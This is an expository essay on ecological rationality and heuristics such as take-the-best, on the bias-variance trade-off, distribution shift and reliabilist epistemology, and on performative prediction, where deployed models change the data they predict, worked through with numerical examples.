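# Ecological rationality and the reliability of AI judgment in environments AI reshapes

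## Judgments that depend on their environment

Ecological rationality is the view that a rule of judgment is good to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment. It comes from the psychology of decision making and goes back to Herbert Simon, who objected in the 1950s to the economist's ideal of a person who knows every option, foresees every consequence and calculates the best choice. Real people lack the information and time to do this, but Simon thought they often do well anyway because their world has regularities that let a simple method work.

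Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, used Simon's image of a pair of scissors to explain how judgment depends on its environment. One blade is the structure of the task environment, and the other is the computing ability of the person acting in it. They complained that psychologists had spent nearly all their effort studying the person rather than the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* makes the same point with birds, some of which pick insects off plants while others catch them in flight. Where there are many insects on the plants and few in the air, picking is the better method, and it makes little sense to ask which method is better in general.

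In the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin built a research programme on this idea. They study heuristics: rules of judgment that use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. As Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe the work, the group writes a heuristic down precisely enough to run on a computer, looks for the environments in which it should do well, tries it on real data, and checks whether people in fact use it. No heuristic is rational or irrational in itself on this view. An older and better-known school, that of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, had measured people's judgments against the laws of logic and probability and counted the departures as errors. Gigerenzer's group asks instead how often the answer is right. (Kahneman and Tversky thought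 the quarrel was mostly about words.)

### Small worlds and uncertainty

The question of fit between rule and environment hardly arises in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds. There the decision maker knows every possible state and every consequence of each act, as in a lottery with printed odds. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) equates small worlds with what the economist Frank Knight called risk, where people know the probabilities by design or from long experience. Someone in a small world can calculate the best choice and prove that it is best.

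Savage himself named two activities that fall outside his decision theory: playing chess and planning a picnic. The rules of chess are fixed and public, but there are roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, too many for any person or machine to go through. A picnic involves few choices, but nobody can list in advance everything that might happen at one. This inability to list what might happen is uncertainty, which Gigerenzer argues is the normal state of medicine, finance and most human affairs.

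The difference affects how far success in one place carries over to another. Chess has too many possible games to calculate, but its rules stay the same, so a method that plays well today will play as well in ten years against the same opponents. Under uncertainty, the only warrant for a rule is its past record, which doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

### Cues and their validity

A cue is an observable feature that someone uses to infer something they cannot observe directly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied a deliberately simple case, judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used nine yes-or-no cues and the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people, which make 3,403 pairs. One cue was whether a city had a football team in the top league. In 30% of the pairs, only one city had a team, and that city was the larger one in 87% of those pairs.

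That 87% is the cue's validity: how often a cue points to the right answer in the cases where it points to any answer. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, write it as

validity = R / (R + W),

where R counts the right inferences and W the wrong ones. Pairs that the cue does not separate drop out of the sum. A cue can therefore have a splendid validity and be nearly useless. Being the national capital was right every time, but it separated only 2% of the pairs.

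A cue's validity is specific to a set of cases. The football cue has a validity of 0.87 among large German cities around 1990, but there is no reason to expect the same figure in a country where the top teams play in small towns.

Suppose an assessor compares job applicants two at a time and judges them by one cue, a certificate from a particular training college. The assessor looks back at 100 pairs in which only one applicant had the certificate and the firm hired both. The certificate holder turned out to be the better worker in 70 of them, so the cue's validity is 70 / (70 + 30), or 0.70. Then the college drops its final examination and gives the certificate to anyone who pays the fee. The assessor keeps using the cue, and it is right in 52 of the next 100 such pairs. Its validity is now 0.52, compared with an expected 0.50 for a coin toss. Chance can easily shift the figure by a few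 percentage points between two samples of 100, but rarely by 18.

The assessor's rule is the same, but it is no longer reliable. Inspecting the rule alone would not reveal this, and the assessor would have no reason to feel less sure. Only the later performance of the people hired could show that the rule had stopped working, and those results take months to arrive.

Simon's work complemented that of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception whose lens model separates how a judge uses evidence from how good that evidence is. In the model, a person judges something from a set of cues. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is connected to the thing judged, and cue use is how much weight the judge gives it. A judge can give a worthless cue a high weight or an excellent cue a low one. In the invented case, cue use stayed the same while validity fell. A later version of the model, as described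 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computes two weighted sums of the same cues, one that best predicts the truth and one that best predicts the judge's answers, and measures how closely they agree.

A cue's validity can change, often because the cue is connected to its target through an intermediary. Goldstein and Gigerenzer give the example of guessing which of two universities is richer by asking which name one has heard. Endowments may be confidential, but newspapers, the intermediary here, write more about rich universities, and people come to recognize the names they read. If editors began to cover universities for their scandals instead, people would recognize the names just as readily but guess worse.

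### Take-the-best

With several cues to hand, a judge needs some way to combine them or to choose among them. The heuristic that Gigerenzer's group has studied most, take-the-best, chooses. For a question with two possible answers it runs as follows:

1. Search the cues in order of validity, beginning with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that separates the two options, that is, where one option has the feature and the other lacks it.
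3. Decide for the option that has it. If no cue separates the options, guess.

(The 1996 version has a step before these: if the judge has heard of only one of the two cities, pick that one.)

Suppose neither of two German cities is the capital, and neither was once an exposition site, which is the cue with the next highest validity, 0.91. The next cue is whether a city has a top football team. Only one of them does, so the search ends and that city is the answer. The other city may have a university, a fast rail connection and the status of a state capital, but no later cue can overrule the one that ended the search. It can be proved that, under certain conditions, ignoring the later cues loses no accuracy compared with a weighted sum of all the cues.

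Critics have pointed out that the method is less frugal than it looks, because somebody must know how valid each cue is and rank the cues before the search can begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual accounts leave out this work. The objection is fair, and it also shows how the method depends on its environment. The three steps contain no information about Germany, and they work there only because of the order of the cues, which someone estimated from a sample of German cities.

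### What a trained model takes from its environment

A machine-learning model does that estimating itself. Its developers give it many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the examples well. Gigerenzer and Goldstein remarked that the simple neural networks of the 1990s set their weights by the same principles as multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several predictors at once. Today's models are much larger and are trained in several stages, but a feature of the input still affects the answer because it helped produce good answers on the training data. The resulting mapping from cues to answers is the model's learned judgment, and it depends on the regularities of the training environment just as the assessor's rule depended on the college's examination. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) note in their review, *When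 Predictions Shape Reality*, that supervised models, which learn from examples with known outcomes, assume a fixed distribution of data.

The comparison with a heuristic is imprecise, because a heuristic ignores most of the information while a model may combine thousands of cues. It is not obvious which copes better when the world changes. If one of a model's cues fails, the others may compensate, whereas take-the-best has no other cue to correct it when its top cue still separates the options but now points the wrong way. Todd and Gigerenzer argue, however, that simple rules can withstand a good deal of change because they rely on the few strongest cues, which tend to last. April is rainy in northern places year after year, but the flowers in May depend on temperature, pests and other things that vary. On this view, a model that has also learned the minor regularities is more vulnerable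 to change. The argument is reasonable, but their tests do not settle it, because they tried their heuristics on held-back portions of the same data sets. This shows how well a rule handles new cases from the same environment, but not whether it still works after the environment changes.

The assessor can name the certificate as the cue in use, but nobody picked the cues of a large neural network one by one, and finding out what it relies on takes experiments. A user can give a language model new information along with a question, which helps when facts have changed since training. However, how much weight the model gives to each part of the new text still depends largely on what it learned before.

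### How environments shift

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Write X for the inputs, or cues, and Y for the outcome. The data then have a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which says how often each combination occurs, and which one can split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

The standard kinds of shift correspond to the part that changes.

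In an input shift (called covariate shift in the literature), the mix of inputs changes, but the relation of inputs to outcomes, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. What counts as a pedestrian does not change at night, so if the model fails, it is because it was trained on too few dark images to learn what pedestrians look like in the dark.

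In a base-rate shift, or label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look as they did before. For example, a test might be positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. In a clinic where one patient in ten is sick, the same result means a 50% chance. Patients who test positive are still more likely to be sick than those who test negative, but a model that still gives them a 90% chance of illness greatly overestimates their risk.

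A concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same inputs now go with different outcomes. The college certificate is an impure case, since more applicants would also come to hold certificates. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, calls concept shift perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

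These kinds of shift describe what has changed but not why. For AI systems the cause matters as much. An exogenous shift has causes outside the AI system. An endogenous shift comes from the use of the system, or from the responses of people and other systems to it. Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of both. An ageing population changes the mix of patients a model assesses, which is an exogenous shift. A triage system may alter when and how patients arrive, which is an endogenous shift in the inputs. And when a model flags a patient as likely to return after discharge, staff may step in and prevent the return. Patients with similar features then return less often than before, so using the model has changed the relation it learned between patients' features and their chance of returning.

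Real cases are usually mixed. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write that shift "is rarely one or the other", and they model the data as a blend of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes independently of it. The terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" can also mislead, because they don't always describe whether the model caused the shift, which is the distinction that matters for AI use. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "exogenous" for a change in the variables at the root of a causal diagram and "endogenous" for a change in how one variable affects another. By that definition, a new law that altered the link between income and default would be endogenous even if no lender used a predictive model.

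Most early work on heuristics did not need to consider environments that respond to judgments. The population of Hamburg, for example, does not depend on anyone's guess about it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected in 2003 that simple rules would go wrong once the environment contained competitors who respond. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, disagree. They argue that simple rules may be more robust because other people are so hard to predict, and they cite a computer tournament that pitted ten strategies against each other in 969 game environments. But each game was played only once, with both players moving at the same time, so no player could study an opponent's rule over many rounds and learn to exploit it. Applicants, traders and advertisers can do this with a widely used AI system.

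If a screening program replaced the assessor in the certificate example, its accuracy would fall from 70 to 52 when the college dropped its examination, whatever the college's reason. If the college did so to save money, the firm can look for another cue, which may stay reliable for years. But if applicants had learned what the program rewards and were queuing up to pay for the certificate, and the college dropped the examination for that reason, the next cue may also fail as soon as applicants learn about it. The firm could not tell from the accuracy figures alone why the college had dropped the examination.

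A good learned rule can fail when its environment changes, whether the use of AI or something else causes the change. We can establish this by reasoning, but how often and how badly such rules fail depends on which cues models actually use and how people respond.

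## Why a simple rule can beat a complex one

A rule that ignores information can be more accurate than one that uses all of it, even when the information is free and correct. When Gigerenzer's group first tested take-the-best against multiple regression in the 1990s, take-the-best was more accurate. The group had expected it to lose a little accuracy in return for being simple. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that they used to ask their audiences to guess how the two methods compared. Nobody guessed that take-the-best would win, and experienced decision theorists consistently put it 5 to 10 percentage points behind.

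### Bias, variance and noise

The explanation is statistical. Suppose a method learns from a sample of data and then predicts a new outcome. With a different sample it would have made a somewhat different prediction. Averaged over all the samples it might have received, its error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the true value. Variance is how much its predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next. Noise is the scatter in the outcomes themselves, which no method can predict.

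Suppose a quantity has a true average of 50, and single observations have a standard deviation of 10. Always guessing 52 gives a squared bias of 4 and no variance. Averaging n observations gives no bias and a variance of 100/n, which is 10 with 10 observations. Noise adds 100 to the error of both methods, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The fixed guess is therefore better with fewer than 25 observations, even though it ignores the data and the average uses all of it correctly. The two methods tie at 25 observations, and the average is better beyond that.

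The guess is more accurate only because it happens to be close to the true value. A fixed guess of 70 would have a squared bias of 400 and would be less accurate than an estimate from a single observation. Ignoring data improves accuracy when whatever replaces the data suits the environment.

Gigerenzer and Brighton give a more realistic case using London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 observations. Higher-degree polynomials are more flexible, so they fitted the samples more closely, but the error on new observations first fell and then rose, and was lowest at degree 4. They also invented a location where the true pattern was a degree-3 polynomial. Degree-2 polynomials predicted new observations there better than degree-10 polynomials did, even though only the degree-10 polynomials could match the true pattern.

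### Environments that suit take-the-best

Nearly all of take-the-best's rivals can reproduce any set of answers it gives, so their bias is no greater than its own. It can therefore beat them only by having lower variance, and the reduction in variance must outweigh any extra bias. Several results show when its bias does no harm.

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved the best-known result. Take-the-best agrees with a weighted sum on every pair if the cues' validities put them in the same order as their weights and each weight exceeds the sum of those after it. Later cues can then never overturn an earlier one. Suppose three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and city A has only the first feature while city B has the other two. The sum favours A by 4 to 3, and take-the-best also picks A because it stops at the first cue. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the sum favours B by 5 to 4, but take-the-best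 still picks A.

Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Martignon proved a stronger result for cues that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed. A cue with validity v has odds of v/(1 − v). If each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all later cues, no method can do better than take-the-best. Validities of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 give odds of 9, 3 and 1.5, which meet the condition because 9 is more than 3 × 1.5 and 3 is more than 1.5. Validities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 give odds of 4, 3 and about 2.3, which fail it because the two weaker cues have combined odds of 7. When both weaker cues point against the top cue, they are more likely to be right, but take-the-best still follows the top cue.

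Real cues are seldom independent, but overlap between them can also help a simple rule. If the later cues mostly repeat the first, looking at them adds little. Anja Dieckmann and Jörg Rieskamp found that when cues were highly correlated, take-the-best matched or beat a rule that keeps searching until two cues agree.

Take-the-best can lose to another rule even where the cue weights fall off steeply. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" variant, which ranks each later cue only on the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. They built artificial environments with uncorrelated cues and steeply falling weights (exactly 4, 2 and 1 with three cues). The greedy variant predicted better, even though take-the-best has no bias in these environments. The reason may be that the greedy variant can find the right cue order more easily. In the three-cue case, the second and third cues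 have validities of 0.75 and 0.625 over all pairs, which are easy to confuse in a small sample. Among the pairs that the top cue leaves undecided, their validities are 1.00 and 0.75, which are easier to tell apart.

Take-the-best beat the greedy variant in another set of environments, where the cues overlapped heavily and every cue was right whenever it separated two objects. In both sets of environments, the difference in performance came almost entirely from variance. The theorem about weights therefore shows when take-the-best loses nothing to a weighted sum, but not when it will learn best from limited data.

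### The comparisons on real data

The main evidence from real data is a set of 20 studies that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran in 1999. The tasks were all paired comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, and half of the data sets came from a textbook on regression. The researchers cross-validated each method by fitting it on one half of the data and testing it on the other. Regression was the most accurate on the half used for fitting, but on the other half it was less accurate on average than both take-the-best and tallying, which just counts the cues in favour of each option. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per judgment on average, against 7.7 for the other two.

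Regression is fairly easy to beat. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a small neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to old ones, and a program that builds decision trees. On the German cities, take-the-best matched or beat them all when it trained on up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when it trained on more. But Chater's group tested every method on the whole data set, including the cities it had trained on, which favours methods that memorize. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison with proper cross-validation, take-the-best did best at every sample size. He found the same pattern in most of the 20 data sets.

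Brighton's result also suggests why take-the-best does better. The cues for the German cities are correlated, and the complex methods try to learn these correlations, while take-the-best ignores them. When Brighton changed take-the-best to account for the correlations, using the greedy ranking of cues, its accuracy dropped to the level of its rivals because there was too little data to estimate the correlations well.

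These comparisons use held-back data, so they test how well rules cope with scarce data, not with change. Suppose the true average in the earlier example moves from 50 to 56 after the observations are collected. The fixed guess of 52 now has a squared bias of 16. The average of the old observations has a squared bias of 36, and collecting more of them beforehand would not have reduced it. If the true average had instead moved to 44, the guess would have a squared bias of 64, and the average of the old observations would still have 36. Low variance does not protect a rule against a shift. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, that complex methods do best in stable conditions, is a claim about change, so it needs to be tested by comparing predictions with what later happened, as in the record of Google Flu Trends.

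### Weighing information lightly

Take-the-best ignores correlations between cues, while regression uses the correlations in the sample without adjustment. A method between these extremes can be more accurate than either. With 25 observations, the guess of 52 and the average each have an expected squared error of 4, leaving noise aside. A forecast halfway between them has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, for a total error of 2, half that of either method alone.

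Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, turned this idea into a general objection. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a statement of which answers are plausible before any data arrive, and then revises it in the light of the data. One such method, closely related to ridge regression, chooses the cue weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²,

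where y holds the outcomes, X holds the cues, and θ is the strength of the prior belief that the weights are small. At θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero. If the method knows in advance which way each cue points, the weights also become more and more alike, and at the limit it just counts cues. In other words, tallying is what remains when the prior is infinitely strong.

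Take-the-best follows from a different prior, which suppresses the correlations between cues found in the data. When this prior is at full strength, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity v and equals 2v − 1, so the football cue with a validity of 0.87 would have a weight of 0.74. Deciding by the strongest available signal then gives the same answers as take-the-best.

Parpart and her colleagues tried priors of many strengths on the 20 data sets from 1999, with a thousand random splits for each sample size. A prior of intermediate strength did best in every data set. They concluded that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that heuristics do well because they approximate priors that suit the environment. They also showed that the better method can depend on the amount of data. In predicting which of two houses had sold for more, take-the-best beat regression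 after training on 20 pairs but lost to it after 100.

This refutes the boldest claim in *Homo Heuristicus*, that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort. It weakens the practical case for heuristics less, because somebody has to choose the strength of the prior, and the best value depends on the environment. The simulations show that some intermediate value performs best, but not that a learner with only ten pairs could have found it beforehand. In the tallying comparison, the researchers also took the direction of each cue from the full data set, and with that help even ordinary regression beat tallying.

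Parpart and her colleagues left open whether people use the intermediate methods or only approximations that take less computation. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) offers some support for a middle position. In that study, people inferred causes from the timing of events, and a model that combined Bayesian inference with simple counts matched their judgments at least as well as purely Bayesian models or earlier heuristics did.

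Another reason to prefer a prior of finite strength in a changing world is that enough new data can overrule it. Someone who weights cues equally will keep doing so however often the rule fails, unless they abandon it altogether.

### Networks that fit everything

Modern neural networks seem to be a counterexample to this account. Many have more adjustable numbers than training examples and can fit those examples perfectly, including any errors in the data. Going by the London temperatures example, they should predict badly, but they often predict well. As a model grows, its error on new cases may first fall and then rise, peaking at about the size where the model can just fit every training example. If the model grows further, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier low point. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019.

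Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, in which both cues equal 1 and the outcome is 10. Any two weights that add up to 10 fit perfectly, including 5 and 5, or 110 and −100. For a new case with cues of 1 and 0.9, the weights of 5 and 5 predict 9.5, close to the outcome of the similar training example, while 110 and −100 predict 20. The usual training method starts near zero and adjusts the weights in small steps, so here it would end up at 5 and 5. When a model has only just enough weights to fit its examples, only one set of values fits, even if those values are extreme. With many more weights, there are usually solutions with less extreme values, and training tends to find them.

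The decomposition into bias, variance and noise still holds, because it is a mathematical identity. Double descent shows that variance need not keep rising with the number of parameters. A training method that favours small weights has much the same effect as Parpart's moderate prior, so a huge network can behave like a simple model. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to which of two models will predict better.

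The scarce-data argument for simple rules is therefore weak against a language model trained on trillions of words, at least for questions its training data cover well. The argument becomes somewhat stronger when the environment changes, because the model may have seen a million examples from the old environment but starts with none from the new one. Double descent doesn't help with this, since the usual demonstrations test models on new cases from the same source as the training data.

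### Choosing the rule

If each heuristic works only in some environments, someone must pick the right one, and that may be harder than applying it. Gigerenzer and Brighton suggest three ways people choose. Memory limits the options, because a person who has heard of only one of two tennis players can go by recognition but knows too little to use take-the-best. Feedback makes people more likely to reuse rules that have worked. People also respond to the structure of the task. In an experiment by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on name recognition to judge which Swiss cities were larger (validity 0.86), but only 54% did so to judge distance from Interlaken (validity 0.51).

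*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* takes the difficulty further. People are supposed to have acquired good heuristics by adapting to their environment, but the paper argues that a process that guaranteed even minimally rational results would need an astronomical amount of computation. To illustrate the scale, nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways and twenty cues in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. These numbers alone don't prove the objection, because ranking cues by validity avoids trying every order. A defender can fairly reply that evolution and learning never guaranteed good results and only had to work well enough in the environments people actually met. But this reply gives no assurance about environments they have not met.

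Feedback cannot fix this quickly either. It favours the rule that worked in the past, so after an unseen change it keeps favouring the old rule until enough failures accumulate. Training a model on past outcomes has the same drawback.

### Which environment counts

If a rule is good only relative to an environment, we have to decide which environment to judge it by. The choice matters most when the environment changes and whoever is using the rule can't see the change. In the earlier example, a college dropped its examination and an assessor went on trusting its certificate. Was the assessor still judging rationally?

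Ecological rationality resembles process reliabilism, a philosophical theory that Alvin Goldman introduced in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Dusi (2024), in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, found that the two theories are compatible only if both are revised. Ecological rationality compares a rule with its rivals, so a rule that is right 30% of the time would count as rational if its only rival were right 20% of the time. Dusi therefore adds a minimum level of accuracy. Goldman's theory did not mention environments, and he listed ignoring relevant evidence among the unreliable processes. Take-the-best ignores such evidence, so it would count as unreliable in every environment. Dusi proposes that a process is rational in an environment if and only if it is usually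 right there under normal conditions.

The words "under normal conditions" are an answer to an old puzzle, which Miracchi (2015), in *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem*, traces to Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen. They imagined that a demon or a malevolent scientist has secretly made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable. We would have the same experiences and think just as carefully, so it seems harsh to call our beliefs unjustified. Dusi's answer is to judge the process by how reliable it is without the demon.

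The dropped examination is an everyday version of the demon, and it is unclear how Dusi's theory should treat it. If dropping the examination created a new environment, the assessor became irrational overnight without any way of knowing, but if it was an abnormal condition, the assessor is still rational. Dusi calls conditions normal when nothing has altered the reliability of the processes a person might use, so almost any unseen shift could count as abnormal. The assessor would then still count as rational when such a shift made their judgments fail, even though these are the failures that someone relying on the judgments most needs to hear about.

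Whether a rule counts as reliable also depends on the period over which it is judged. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives the example of storm forecasting, which became more accurate with better instruments and may become less accurate if the climate grows more erratic. The assessor was right in 70 of 100 pairs before the change and 52 of 100 after it. If "reliable" means right at least 60% of the time, the rule passes on its whole record, with 122 out of 200, or 61%, but fails on its recent record. Frise also considers a stricter standard, by which a process is reliable only if its running record never falls below the mark. If the assessor continues at 52%, its overall record will drop below 60% after another 25 pairs or so. By the stricter standard, the rule was then never reliable, even while the college still held its examination. Frise argues that every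 plausible choice of period has implausible results. Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, replies that this gives no new reason to reject reliabilism. For practical purposes, the recent record is surely the best one to use, though it is also the shortest and so the noisiest.

Most reliabilists and most theorists of ecological rationality are externalists. Externalism, as Frise defines it, is the view that two people who are mentally alike can differ in what they are justified in believing. In *Ecological rationality without externalism*, Thorstad (2026) argues that rationality can depend on the environment without externalism, and that such an account keeps many of the advantages of the usual one while avoiding its main difficulties. He applies it to people caught in poverty traps, where being poor helps keep a person poor.

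If giving up externalism means that people who are mentally alike must be equally rational, the assessor does not become irrational on the day the college changes its policy. The assessor becomes irrational, if at all, when signs of the change arrive and the assessor ignores them. This seems a fairer way to judge a person, but it doesn't make the certificate more informative. A firm that relies on a trained model needs to know how often the model is right in the current environment, which is what the reliabilist cares about. But the firm has only the model's past record and whatever signs of change it has looked for.

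## Predictions that change what they predict

A past record can mislead even when nothing seems to have changed, because the judgments may have helped produce the outcomes. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, gave the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives them better service. If better service brings larger tips, those customers will tip more than they otherwise would, and he will think he was right about them.

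Suppose every customer tips 20% for good service and 10% for poor service, and a waiter gives good service only to customers in suits. On his record, customers in suits always tip a higher percentage than the others, so wearing a suit is a cue to better tipping with a validity of 1.00. If he served everyone equally well, the cue would not predict tips at all. Brunswik's lens model treats a cue's validity and a judge's use of it as separate quantities, but here the waiter's use of the cue creates its validity. A model trained on the restaurant's records would learn the same cue, and its predictions would be accurate as long as the waiters acted on them.

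The waiter could test his judgment by serving some of his favourites badly and some of the other customers well. But if his judgment is good, the experiment will cost him tips, and Einhorn and Hogarth were not sure that people who understood the problem would give up the money to find out. Employers have a related difficulty because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. In a formal model from 1978, the two psychologists combined such missing outcomes with effects like the waiter's influence on his tips. They found a wide range of conditions in which people become overconfident in poor judgment and stay that way.

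### Forecasts that come true after publication

The waiter's prediction is self-fulfilling, but economists worried more about self-defeating ones. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome, making such forecasts invalid.

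Herbert Simon replied in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a paper on prices. Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect). Say a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and publishing a forecast of p changes the candidate's share to

R(p) = 0.70 − 0.25p.

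Suppose a candidate's vote share equals 0.70 minus 0.25 times the share a pollster publishes. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 55%. Publishing 56% would make the forecast exactly right, since 0.70 − 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.56.

Simon argues that some forecast will come true whatever the formula, provided the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote share up the side, forecast and result are equal along the diagonal. The response curve starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal, because a vote share can't be less than 0, and ends at the right edge on or below it, because a share can't be more than 1. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

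If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays correct once it is published. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters get complacent and stay home whenever the forecast vote share is 50% or more, which leaves the candidate with 45%. If the forecast is below 50%, they turn out and the candidate gets 55%, so no published forecast is correct.

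Simon proved that an accurate forecast exists but didn't show how to find it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make calibrated predictions just by watching how people respond. The method doesn't need a continuous response, because the forecaster can choose between predictions at random. With the complacent supporters, a pollster could publish 49% in half of a long series of elections and 51% in the other half. The results would be 55% and 45% respectively, so forecasts and results would both average 50%.

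That pollster's forecast is of little use, and Perdomo proved more generally that predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. As an extreme case, suppose each student's chance of finishing a course equals whatever chance the forecaster states. If the forecaster says 50% for everyone, half of them finish. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. Saying 100% for everyone would also be calibrated, with no error.

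### From one forecast to a trained model

Simon's pollster published one number about a whole electorate, whereas a trained model makes a separate prediction for each case, and people may respond by changing their features as well as their outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to such models and gave the field its name. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely.

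Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The central device is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that appears once model θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on cases from a distribution D, where the loss is a penalty for the error on each case. The model's performative risk is then

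PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases it has to predict.

This gives two senses in which a model can be the best. A stable point, θ<sub>S</sub>, is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. An optimal point, θ<sub>O</sub>, has the lowest performative risk of any model:

θ<sub>S</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> Risk(θ, D(θ<sub>S</sub>)), and

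θ<sub>O</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> Risk(θ, D(θ)),

where argmin means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. The first formula compares all models on the same data, while the second scores each model on the data it would itself bring about.

Developers can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and testing whether a new model fitted to those data does better. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that optimality is much harder to check, because it depends on the data that every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers. At such a point, the data give developers no reason to change the model, though a different model might do better once in use.

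When performance slips, the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. In the theory's idealized version, each new model is the best fit to the data that appeared under the previous one:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> Risk(θ, D(θ<sub>t</sub>)).

If the sequence settles down, it does so at a stable point.

### What repeated retraining does

A shop might forecast a product's weekly sales as a single number, θ, and give the product more shelf space when the forecast is higher. In this example, average sales are 10 + 0.5θ, and the variance is fixed. The loss is the squared error, (y − θ)², where y is actual sales. The average minimizes the expected loss, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + 0.5θ. The table shows the forecasts for this response and three others, starting from 0.

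| Average outcome | Forecasts after 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | grows without limit |
| 10 − 0.5θ | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | settles near 6.7 |
| 10 − 1.2θ | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | swings more and more widely |

The first two responses push outcomes towards the forecast, while the last two push them away, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts delays there. With either kind, the forecast can settle or fail to settle as the model is retrained. The second response has a stable point at −50, but retraining moves the forecast away from it, increasing the distance from 50 to 60 and then to 72.

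Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model if

ε < μ/β.

When the model's parameters change by some distance, the distribution of cases moves by at most the sensitivity, ε, times that distance. The distribution's movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance you would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other. The least amount by which the loss curves upward as the parameters change is μ, so when μ is large, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/μ.

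For squared error, μ and β both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The shop's first response has ε = 0.5, and the distance to the stable point halves each round. Because ε doesn't depend on the response's sign, the predictions settle under both responses of size 0.5 but not under either response of size 1.2.

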